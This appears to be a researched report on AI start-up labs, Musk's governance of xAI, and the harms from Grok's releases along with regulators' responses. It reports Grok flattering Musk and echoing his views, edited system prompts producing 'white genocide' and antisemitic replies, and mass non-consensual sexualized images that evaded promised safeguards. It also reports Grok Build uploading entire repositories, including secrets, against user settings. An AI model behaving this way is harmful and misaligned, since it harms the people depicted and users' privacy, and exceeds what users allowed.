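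Reflection AI has raised more money but has so far produced a weaker result. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both from DeepMind, founded it in March 2024 to build coding agents, and later presented it as an American answer to DeepSeek. FutureSearch counts about $4.6 billion raised. More than half of that comes from a March 2026 round at a $25 billion valuation. Laskin was still describing that round as under way in April, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026).

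Reflection's first model, Beam, came out in October 2026. Reflection trained it for two months on several thousand chips, and built a system that could detect some errors in the data and resume training from an earlier point (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). The company told Fortune that Beam scored about as well as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which a newer version had already replaced (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Artificial Analysis gives Beam 18 points, against 32 for the newer Zhipu model. Reflection is relying mainly on cost. It is betting that businesses will accept a somewhat weaker model if it needs far fewer tokens to finish a task (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). That could work for routine jobs, but someone still has to repeat or correct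 a cheap attempt that fails.

FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11% chance of having the top open-weight model at any time before 2028. Its median forecast for Reflection's annualized revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. Reflection pays about $150 million a month to rent chips at Colossus 2, so even the top of that range would cover less than three months' rent. In October NVIDIA, which had already invested $800 million, was discussing a larger stake, a supply of chips, or a deal to hire Reflection's staff and license its technology.

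Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the hardest of these labs to judge because outsiders have almost nothing to test. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after he left OpenAI. They planned to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, and to sell nothing until they had. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and hired Gross after Sutskever refused. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that SSI had no revenue and listed 33 people on LinkedIn, though investors had valued it at about $30 billion the year before.

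*Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that NVIDIA took a substantial stake in SSI in July 2026, which SSI said would let it expand its compute tenfold within 12 months. Other outlets put the investment at $5 billion. NVIDIA said it had examined SSI's secret research before investing, which is better evidence than Sutskever's reputation alone. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that a first model might be close. Releasing one would depart from SSI's original plan, but would let outsiders check whether its research has produced anything the larger labs lack.

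Well-known researchers have also raised very large first funding rounds for labs that don't mainly compete on language models. Yann LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris in December 2025, after leaving Meta, and raised $1.03 billion. He thinks language models are a dead end, and the lab is building systems that learn to predict how the physical world changes. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised about as much for Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning instead of human text. If either is right, the usual rankings won't reflect his lab's progress for years.

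NVIDIA has backed Mistral, Thinking Machines, Reflection, SSI and LeCun's lab, as it once backed Inflection. Its money helps them survive but is little evidence of which will succeed, because a chipmaker gains from having many competing customers and gets part of its investment back when the labs buy or rent its chips.

### Why did the five fall short?

Inflection could afford to train its last model before the Microsoft deal, but it had no income to pay for the next one, at a time when each new generation cost several times more than the last. Too little compute, the most common explanation for why new labs fell short, doesn't fit Inflection well. Inflection said the model took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8 trillion trillion operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek trained V3 nine months later with less than half as much. Adept's own account of its exit is consistent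 with the same funding problem. Stability AI was in a worse position because it could not pay for computing it had already used.

Character.AI and Stability lacked users who would pay much more than it cost to serve them. A lack of users overall explains even less of why they fell short. Character.AI had 20 million users a month and Stability's Stable Diffusion was widely used, while Anthropic began with no audience.

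It is hard to test whether losing staff makes a lab fail. In the deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the labs exited by having their staff leave, so the departures can't also have caused the exit. Labs that carried on after losing people are more informative. xAI lost all 11 of its original researchers and was close to the lead again in August 2026, and Thinking Machines released its best model after several founders had gone. Stability never recovered its position in image models after its researchers left, but it was already almost out of money, which gave them a good reason to leave.

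Most of these labs probably ran out of time to find paying customers before they had to pay for their next training run. Choosing the wrong product is a less convincing explanation, and it fits nearly every case partly because it is so easy to say in hindsight. Adept had the right idea. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered agents that could operate a computer within seven months of Adept's deal with Amazon, and such agents are now a large business. Aleph Alpha and Mistral made much the same promise of European independence, with very different results. How much time a lab gets depends heavily on its investors. SSI's investors have so far given it more than two years and several billion dollars without asking for a product.

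These cases can't give reliable odds for a new lab. Of the eight start-ups covered so far, three reached the frontier: Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 14% to 69%. But they are well known because they raised a lot of money or did something impressive. Labs that failed quietly are missing, so the true rate is probably lower. Timing matters too, because Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all sought exits in 2024, when rich companies urgently needed researchers.

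Whether a paid exit is a failure depends on what the backers wanted. Character.AI's investors made about 2.5 times their money in 17 months, a better return than most start-ups produce. But any backer who wanted another independent frontier lab instead saw Shazeer go on to help lead Google's work on Gemini.

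## What has Musk's personal control meant for the company and for Grok's answers?

Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, xAI's parent, and no one can remove him as its head without his own vote. He has used this power to move people, chips and money quickly among his companies. xAI has repeatedly changed Grok's instructions after he complained about its answers.

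### Who can overrule Musk

xAI began with a modest outside check. As a Nevada benefit corporation it had promised a positive impact on society and the environment, and The Decoder reported that it had to have an outsider assess its record every year and publish the result. It gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites CNBC's search of state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at about that time for abandoning its own public mission. xAI made no announcement, and a year later Fortune (2025) still listed it as a benefit corporation. The change probably made little practical difference, because in general only a benefit corporation's shareholders and directors can enforce its promises, and Musk controlled the company. But the promise would also have cost him little to keep.

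SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his voting power afterwards at 82.4%. Nearly all of it comes from his 91.6% of the Class B shares. Class B holders also elect five of the eight directors by themselves, and only they can remove Musk. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which fund overseers pointed out that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk can be removed only if he votes for it.

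Musk could keep most of this power while owning very little of SpaceX. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold, so his sales would shrink Class B as well as his own stake. Other people hold about 480 million Class B shares. Musk can elect most of the board as long as he holds slightly more than that, which would be under 4% of the whole company.

He may not need to own those shares outright, because he can already vote 1.3 billion Class B shares that SpaceX has granted him but that he may never earn. He earns them only if the company meets a series of market-value targets and other goals. For a billion of them, SpaceX must settle a million people on Mars. For the rest, which replaced a stock award from xAI, it must build data centers in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, roughly 80,000 times the power of Colossus 2.

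Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, accept that investors who think Musk is the best person to make SpaceX grow have a reason to let him set its strategy. But they argue that investors can't infer from his talent how he will divide the gains between himself and other shareholders. He could also sell most of his stake, which would give him less reason to care about the share price. He is 54 and may get worse at the job, and the prospectus does not disclose who would control his shares after his death.

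Their remaining objection, that Musk can spend as little time on SpaceX as he likes, has the most supporting evidence. He spent long periods away from Tesla while buying Twitter and later while leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. SpaceX warns investors that he does not work full time on its businesses. His other activities can cause trouble even when they don't take him away from the company. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), the prospectus shows that his outside involvements, from DOGE to Brazil, could threaten SpaceX's government business.

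Five of the eight directors count as independent under stock exchange rules. But three of the seven besides Musk are current or former Tesla directors, and a fourth, Gwynne Shotwell, works for him as SpaceX's president. Donald Harrison, also a director, is a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI and rents its chips. The board has no power to stop Musk, though it may give him good advice.

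Other leading labs also concentrate power, though usually with more limits. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes in Google's parent company, but neither is its chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board controls its business, and Delaware's attorney general has promised to hold the company to its safety commitments (Delaware News, 2025). At Anthropic, a trust whose members cannot directly hold company stock elects most of the board, while the founders control most other votes. Such checks can fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

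### Why all 11 founders left

Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left early in 2025. Babuschkin, who had led xAI's engineering, left that August to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. Yuhuai Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned within two days of each other in February, and the remaining five founders had left by the end of March.

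Most of them left with friendly public messages, but those are weak evidence that they were happy, because founders usually hold a lot of stock and SpaceX was preparing to list its shares. Robert Keele, xAI's top lawyer, was a little more open when he left in August 2025. He said he wanted more time with his children, but also that he and Musk saw the world differently. The Wall Street Journal reported that some departing executives had clashed with Musk's advisers over the company's management and finances.

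Musk said xAI had outgrown its structure. In February 2026 he said he had reorganized it to work faster, which meant parting with some people. In March, while managers from SpaceX and Tesla were auditing xAI's work, he wrote that the company was "not built right" the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He had been in charge from the start, so this criticism also applies to him. The Financial Times reported that he had forced out founders because the company's coding products were doing badly. If so, at least some of these departures were dismissals.

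Lower-ranking staff also went through repeated changes. In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 of the workers who labeled data and graded Grok's answers, who were then its largest group of employees. It reorganized into four development teams in February 2026, with more layoffs, and restructured the Grok team again in May. Macrohard, a Musk project from this period, aims to simulate an entire software company with AI agents. Business Insider reported in March that it had stalled. In June SpaceX said that it was still at a very early stage and that the financial terms of Tesla's involvement were unsettled.

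Michael Nicolls, a senior manager of SpaceX's Starlink business, became xAI's president in April 2026. Since then the company has found large tenants for its data centers, released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within two and a half months, and reported a small operating profit, its first. That is a much better record than the previous winter's, when it produced only incremental updates.

The new managers deserve some of the credit, but how much is unclear, because Musk and the earlier team had ordered many of the chips, and Cursor supplied data and engineers. The reorganization may also have caused part of the earlier slump, since a lab that replaces its research leaders will probably lose some months of work. Still, the results suggest that xAI could recover without its founders. Grok 5, already more than eight months late, will be a better test of the new team.

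### Deals among Musk's companies

In December 2023 Musk had NVIDIA send X 12,000 H100 chips meant for Tesla. In exchange, Tesla got chips from X's later orders. When CNBC reported the swap in June 2024, Musk said Tesla had nowhere to install the chips and they would have sat in a warehouse. If that was true, the swap may have done Tesla little harm, and xAI and X got scarce equipment months sooner.

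Some Tesla shareholders sued Musk in Delaware the same month. They alleged that he had founded xAI to do work that belonged to Tesla, which he had long promoted as an AI company, and that he had diverted Tesla's engineers and chips to xAI. They said Tesla's board had allowed this, and they wanted Musk to hand his stake in xAI to Tesla.

Musk's other companies later supplied xAI with money as well as chips. SpaceX agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI in mid-2025 and bought the whole company seven months later at about twice the valuation. Its large paper gain therefore rested on a price set between Musk's own companies. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI in January 2026. Its holding became about 19 million SpaceX shares, worth $2.56 billion at the June offering price, a gain of 28%.

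The companies also do a good deal of ordinary business with each other. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, and $303 million more in the first four months of 2026, mostly large batteries. SpaceX says in its prospectus that its own agreements with Tesla are on terms at least as good as an unrelated company would get, but the entry on xAI's agreements with Tesla contains no such assurance.

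The largest of these arrangements is with Valor, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias. xAI leases chips and other equipment from Valor under three contracts totaling $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. The terms may be fair, since xAI needed someone to pay for chips before it had much income. Gracias also sits on the committee that advises on Musk's pay, which he could not do if SpaceX had to follow the usual rule that every member be independent.

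SpaceX's audit committee, which started with two independent directors, must review most new transactions with insiders. But Musk can elect and remove the directors who serve on it. The charter also leaves him and other directors free to take many business opportunities for themselves. It makes an exception for opportunities that reach a director expressly and solely through his role at SpaceX, so Bebchuk and Kastiel slightly overstate the charter's reach when they say it covers any opportunity presented to SpaceX. Still, someone who runs several companies can often easily argue that an offer reached him in another role.

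Shareholders who object will find it hard to sue. To bring a case on SpaceX's behalf, they need to hold 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. SpaceX's bylaws rule out jury trials, and they also rule out class actions unless the company agrees to them. Under the Texas law that applies to SpaceX, a shareholder must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

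Musk faced a stricter test under Delaware law when he defended an earlier deal between his companies, Tesla's 2016 purchase of the solar company SolarCity. A judge examined both the price and how Tesla had reached it. He criticized Musk's involvement but ruled for him in 2022 because the price was fair. In Texas, Musk might win without having to show that a price was fair.

Investors have done well, which is his defenders' best argument. SpaceX's shares rose roughly 40% between the xAI merger and mid-October, and early xAI shareholders gained much more. But a rising share price can't show whether the merger was fair to both sides. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received 20% of the combined company. If xAI was worth only $150 billion, they should have received 13%, and SpaceX's other shareholders bore their part of an $80 billion overpayment.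 Their shares could have risen despite that loss. Musk would have gained from a high price for xAI only if he owned a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX.

### How xAI steered Grok's politics

In February 2025, users who asked Grok 3 to show its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin said a recent hire from OpenAI had added it without approval, and xAI removed it. If his explanation is right, Musk didn't order the change, but one employee could alter what Grok told the public about the company's owner without anyone checking. The same weakness contributed to an incident in May, after which xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts.

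Musk's influence is easier to see in the changes that followed his public complaints. In June a user objected when Grok said that right-wing political violence in America tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July xAI added new instructions. According to Fortune (2025), one told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and another told it not to avoid well-supported claims that were politically incorrect.

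Musk also objected when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. He said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok then answered "low fertility rates" (WUSF, 2025), which are one of Musk's best-known concerns. He can defend some of his complaints as corrections of fact, but this question has no factual answer, so the change replaced Grok's earlier opinion with Musk's.

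The New York Times tested how much each of these changes to Grok's instructions affected its answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its paid developer API. They added the system prompts xAI had used on different dates to recreate earlier versions of the public chatbot.

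By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The answers moved sharply left after xAI's first update following the antisemitic posts of early July, then back within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

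These counts alone are fairly weak evidence of a shift to the right. If 35 answers changed and each was equally likely to move left or right, at least 21 would move right about 16% of the time. The content of the answers is more convincing. In May Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it said the data suggested the left was associated with more incidents. The version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. That is good evidence that the public chatbot's slant came from xAI's instructions.

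The reporters' test may not have reproduced Grok's ability on X to read other posts before it answers. The results apply to Grok as it was in the summer of 2025, and xAI has replaced the underlying model several times since.

Grok 4, released that July, sometimes deferred to Musk without being told to. When users asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the system prompt telling it to do so. xAI said that the model, having no opinion of its own, looked for what the company or Musk had said to match its answer to theirs. xAI then instructed it not to do this. That November, around the release of Grok 4.1, the chatbot began to praise Musk extravagantly, ranking him as the world's top human. Musk blamed users for manipulating it with their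 questions.

Musk has less control over Grok's politics than he would like. In a May 2025 study by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, Americans rated the political slant of answers from many AI models. They saw xAI's models as leaning left, more so than those of any other company except OpenAI. A few lines of instructions in a prompt can override a model's training on only some subjects. In June 2025 Musk proposed changing the training itself by having Grok rewrite its training material to correct what he saw as errors and then learn from the new version. Outsiders would find that much harder to detect than an edit to a published prompt.

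Every AI company influences how its models handle politics. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people in 2024 after its efforts to make them diverse produced Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. In Musk's defense, he argues about Grok's answers in public, while employees at other labs make similar choices that few users hear about. But a general rule written in advance is easier to apply consistently than a series of fixes to answers the owner dislikes. xAI's method also fits badly with its promise of a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, because it gives one person's opinions so much weight.

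### Fast decisions and few checks

Musk's control has made xAI faster. He chose the first Memphis site in about a week, and he could merge xAI with SpaceX without persuading an independent owner on the other side. When Grok fell behind in 2026, he made a decision that might have taken a committee months, leasing computing power to Anthropic, which he had publicly dismissed the previous September.

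Musk's personal control suits building data centers better than running a chatbot. If he orders too many chips, the mistake soon appears in the accounts, and most of the cost falls on investors who knew he was in charge. But if he has Grok's answer to a political question changed and gets it wrong, millions of people may read it without knowing that anyone changed it. xAI could guard against this without losing much speed, for example by having a second person approve every change to Grok's instructions and testing each change overnight on a fixed set of questions. Musk could overrule that check, though, unless he agreed to be bound by it.

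## What harm have Grok's releases done, and how have authorities responded?

xAI promised a second check on changes to Grok's instructions in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit made the chatbot lecture strangers about South Africa. It has had three more serious incidents since then. In the worst, users got Grok to make millions of sexualized images, some of which appeared to show children. Authorities in Europe, Asia and North America responded, but by early December 2026 neither the European Commission nor Britain's online safety regulator had reached a decision.

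### "White genocide" in unrelated replies

On May 14, 2025, X users who asked Grok about a baseball player's salary or a video of a fish got replies about violence against white farmers in South Africa. Grok brought up the claim that the country's white minority faces genocide. Musk has often promoted this claim, and a South African court had called it imaginary that February. Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim.

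The cause was a change to the system prompt for the version of Grok that answers posts on X. The system prompt accompanies every question, so an instruction to take a position on one subject can affect answers about unrelated ones, especially if it doesn't specify when it applies.

xAI said that someone had made the change at about 3:15 that morning, California time, without authorization and by getting around its review process. The replies had largely stopped by the next day. Nobody has published a full count of them. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch Grok's answers around the clock.

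Weak review was clearly part of the cause, since one person could put a political message in front of X's whole audience in the middle of the night. The edit was deliberate, but xAI never named the person or explained the motive, so it is impossible to tell whether they were acting on what they took to be Musk's wishes. The direct harm was probably small because the replies were so out of place that most readers could tell something was wrong, though a subtler edit might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

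### The antisemitic posts of July 8, 2025

The new checks didn't prevent a worse failure eight weeks later. On July 8, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain. It also told users how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota policy researcher, and rape him. In other replies, it insulted Turkey's president and Poland's prime minister.

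xAI apologized on July 12. It said that an update late on July 7 had brought back old instructions, which stayed in use for about 16 hours. They told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Grok reads the surrounding conversation before it answers, so when users wrote extremist posts, these instructions encouraged it to write more of the same. xAI turned off Grok's text replies, deleted many of the posts, removed the old instructions and rewrote that part of the system. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

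This explanation is plausible, but it makes the incident sound more accidental than it was. xAI had already been loosening Grok on purpose after Musk complained about its politics, and the old instructions had a similar effect. Deliberate loosening was therefore the main cause, and weak testing let the result reach the public. A trial run with a few dozen hostile posts would probably have exposed the problem. Haste may have contributed, because xAI was about to launch its new flagship model, Grok 4, though that model did not write these posts.

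A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content on July 9, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. The posts harmed particular people, such as Stancil. They also did more general harm, because a chatbot that Musk advertised as truth-seeking had repeated Nazi propaganda to a very large audience, though the number of people who saw the posts is unknown.

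### Sexualized images of real women and children

Users had been getting Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. That August xAI gave its image and video generator a "spicy" setting that allowed sexual content. Shortly before Christmas, X added a button for editing any picture on the site with Grok. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly under her post. By the end of December such requests had become a craze. Some users asked Grok for sexual poses, and others asked it to add blood and bruises.

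Several groups tried to measure it.

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit | December 25 to January 1 | Sample of 20,000 images | 2% of people appeared to be 18 or younger; 30 images showed young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes |
| Reuters | 10 minutes on January 2 | Reading public requests to Grok | 102 attempts to put women in bikinis |
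| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | 24 hours from January 5 | Images posted by Grok's account | 6,700 sexualized images an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days from December 31 | Estimate from 4.4 million images | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 11 days from December 29 | Random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children |

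The estimates for adults agree fairly well. Oh's hourly rate would give about 1.4 million images over nine days, not far below the Times' figure. CCDH's total is higher partly because it covers a longer period and uses a broad definition that includes people in swimwear. Musk's company sued CCDH in 2023 and lost, but that dispute is not a reason to reject an estimate based on a random sample.

The figure for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample, which gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. AI Forensics found 30 in a sample of the same size, which would correspond to only about 7,000 out of 4.6 million, though it looked at an earlier week and used a different definition. Judging age from a picture adds more error. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok made at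 least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's number is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and some images of children in swimwear would not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

None of these figures is a count of victims, because one woman might appear in hundreds of images, and some images showed people who don't exist or who had asked for the edit. CCDH did not examine the requests, so it could not separate these cases. Irish police records give a firmer minimum for one small country. By March 3, police there had 244 investigations under way, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material.

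The counts also leave out pictures users made privately. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items from Grok's own website and app, and judged that almost 10% showed very young, photorealistic people in sexual activity. The sample was not random, so it can't show how common such material was. Still, the finding seems inconsistent with Musk's statement on January 14 that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

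X first restricted Grok on January 9, when it limited image replies by Grok's account to paying subscribers. Everyone could still use the edit button and Grok's own app. On January 14, xAI said it would stop Grok from putting real people on X in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The craze lasted about three weeks, but Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a WIRED investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website in June, five months after xAI's announcement.

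xAI's explanation put most of the blame on users. X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who uploaded it. That is a reasonable rule for punishing users, but it doesn't explain why Grok carried out the requests. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, the team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed Grok's safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

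Here too, the best explanation is that xAI and X deliberately loosened restrictions. xAI chose to offer sexual content, X chose to let strangers edit each other's photographs, and the companies at first restricted one route to the feature instead of turning it off. CNN reported that before the craze began, Musk had complained internally that image generation was too restricted. The small safety team made the failure more likely and slowed the fix. Haste is a weaker explanation, because journalists had reported seven months earlier that Grok was undressing women.

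### A coding tool that uploaded whole projects

Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, works on the files on a programmer's computer. On July 14, 2026, the researcher Tinh Dang reported that it was copying users' entire repositories to xAI's cloud storage. A repository holds all the code for a project and the history of every change to it. The copies included passwords, access keys, and files that users had told the agent not to open. Grok Build copied repositories even when users had turned off the setting that let xAI use their data to improve its models.

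Dang calculated that Grok Build had uploaded 27,800 times as much data as its task required, far more than competing tools did. At that ratio, a job that needed 100 kilobytes of code would send xAI about 2.8 gigabytes. Programmers were already using the tool in mid-May, so the uploads may have lasted up to two months. xAI has not said how many customers the uploads affected.

xAI stopped the uploads the same day by changing a setting on its servers, and Musk promised to delete the data. Two days later the company published Grok Build's code, so that outsiders could check what the program sent. They can't check whether xAI deleted every copy. Careful customers also had to replace any passwords and keys in their repositories, because deletion doesn't help if someone has already read them.

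The server setting suggests that engineers built the uploading deliberately. It is unknown whether xAI wanted the code for training, though records of programmers' work had just proved very valuable for Grok 4.5. The feature most likely reached customers in this form because xAI's review was weak. Anyone checking the privacy controls should have switched off data sharing and looked at what the program still sent. xAI was also rushing to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, which probably left less time for such checks.

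### What regulators have achieved

The image scandal led to by far the strongest official response.

| Authority | First action in 2026 | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Opened a case on January 26 | No decision by December 3 |
| Ofcom (United Kingdom) | Opened a case on January 12 | No finding; narrowed the case on October 14 |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | Opened an inquiry in February | No known decision |
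| Privacy Commissioner (Canada) | Extended an investigation of X to xAI in January | Found on June 11 that Grok had broken privacy law |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on February 3 | Musk ignored a summons for April 20; the investigation continued |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on January 10 | Restored access on February 1 |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on January 11 | Restored access on January 23 |
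| Philippines | Blocked Grok on January 16 | Restored access on January 21 |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on January 14 | Demanded on January 16 that xAI stop |

The three Asian governments got the quickest results. The Philippines restored access after five days, when xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia did so after X added safeguards. Blocking a service also cuts off people who use it harmlessly. In the Reuters tests, Grok was still making such images elsewhere after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access. But a block takes effect within hours and doesn't require proof that a company broke its legal duties.

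The European Commission has more power but moves much more slowly. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and limited the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special report on those risks beforehand, as the law requires for features with a critical effect. The Commission had already ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X*.

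X's defense on the first question looks weak. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports had to cover Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X might argue that it belongs to a different service. Grok's public replies on X support Vergnolle's view, but it is less clear that the reports had to cover images made in Grok's separate app.

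The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. On 2025 figures, that would be about $1.1 billion if the Commission counted all of SpaceX's revenue, or about $190 million if it counted only the segment that contains X and xAI. Clubic reports that SpaceX estimated its legal risks over Grok, from all sources, at more than €460 million.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for violations that did not involve Grok, including the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, after a two-year investigation. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposals for fixing the violations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is still asking a European court to cancel the fine and that the American government backed its challenge in September.

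The Commission is often slow, so this American pressure may not explain the pace of the Grok case. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements, which the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on December 3. At that speed, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the second half of 2028. The Commission has also punished poor risk reporting. It fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for an assessment that relied on general information about online shopping instead of the risks of its own service, as Sarah K (2026) describes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*.

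A gap in Britain's Online Safety Act limits how far Ofcom, the regulator, can investigate Grok. The Act covers services where users share content with one another, search engines, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that makes an illegal picture for one person may be none of these. Ofcom therefore cannot investigate the separate Grok service for creating such images, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains, and in February it ruled xAI out of its investigation. It can still examine what Grok did on X. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom researchers planned to test Grok there in February and March with their own accounts and devices.

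The test accounts may have helped Ofcom secure the one concrete change it got from X, a fix to its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, in certain conditions, accounts that had not proved their users were adults could still see pornography behind X's age gate. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom says the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. Ofcom then set aside the questions about children's access to harmful content without a finding, so that it could concentrate on illegal content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

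In November 2026, Ireland's data regulator also got X to suspend training AI models on information that Grok Bot, an agent that works inside users' apps and accounts, had gathered about other people. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* says that X confirmed the suspension. The regulator needed only a request to get this, whereas a formal decision on the deepfakes could lead to a large fine and has to survive an appeal.

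French prosecutors have the broadest case, which began with suspected manipulation of X's algorithms and grew to include Holocaust denial by Grok and the sexual deepfakes. In March 2026 Le Monde reported that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. If they could prove that, it would be the clearest evidence of deliberate harm in any of these incidents. But Musk's jokes about the craze could equally mean that he didn't take it seriously.

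The most lasting result may be a new EU law, which from December 2, 2026 bans AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies cannot offer an image system in the EU without adequate safeguards, such as detecting abusive use (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The law applies to the AI system, so it avoids the argument about whether Grok is part of X. However, enforcement will depend on national authorities, and 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper way to enforce the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

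### Private suits

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over sexualized images of her, including one made from a childhood photograph. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in California in March after a Grok user turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images. The city of Baltimore brought a consumer protection case the same month, and British MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information. Vergnolle notes accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material, which would be more serious than failing to block it.

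The American cases depend partly on who made the images. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs argue that it doesn't protect xAI, because Grok made the images itself. Some also argue that Grok is a defective product and that the harm begins when it creates an image, whether or not anyone shares it. xAI's best reply is that Grok makes these images only when a user asks. That reply is stronger when someone has tricked a general tool than when the tool has carried out a plain request to undress a stranger.

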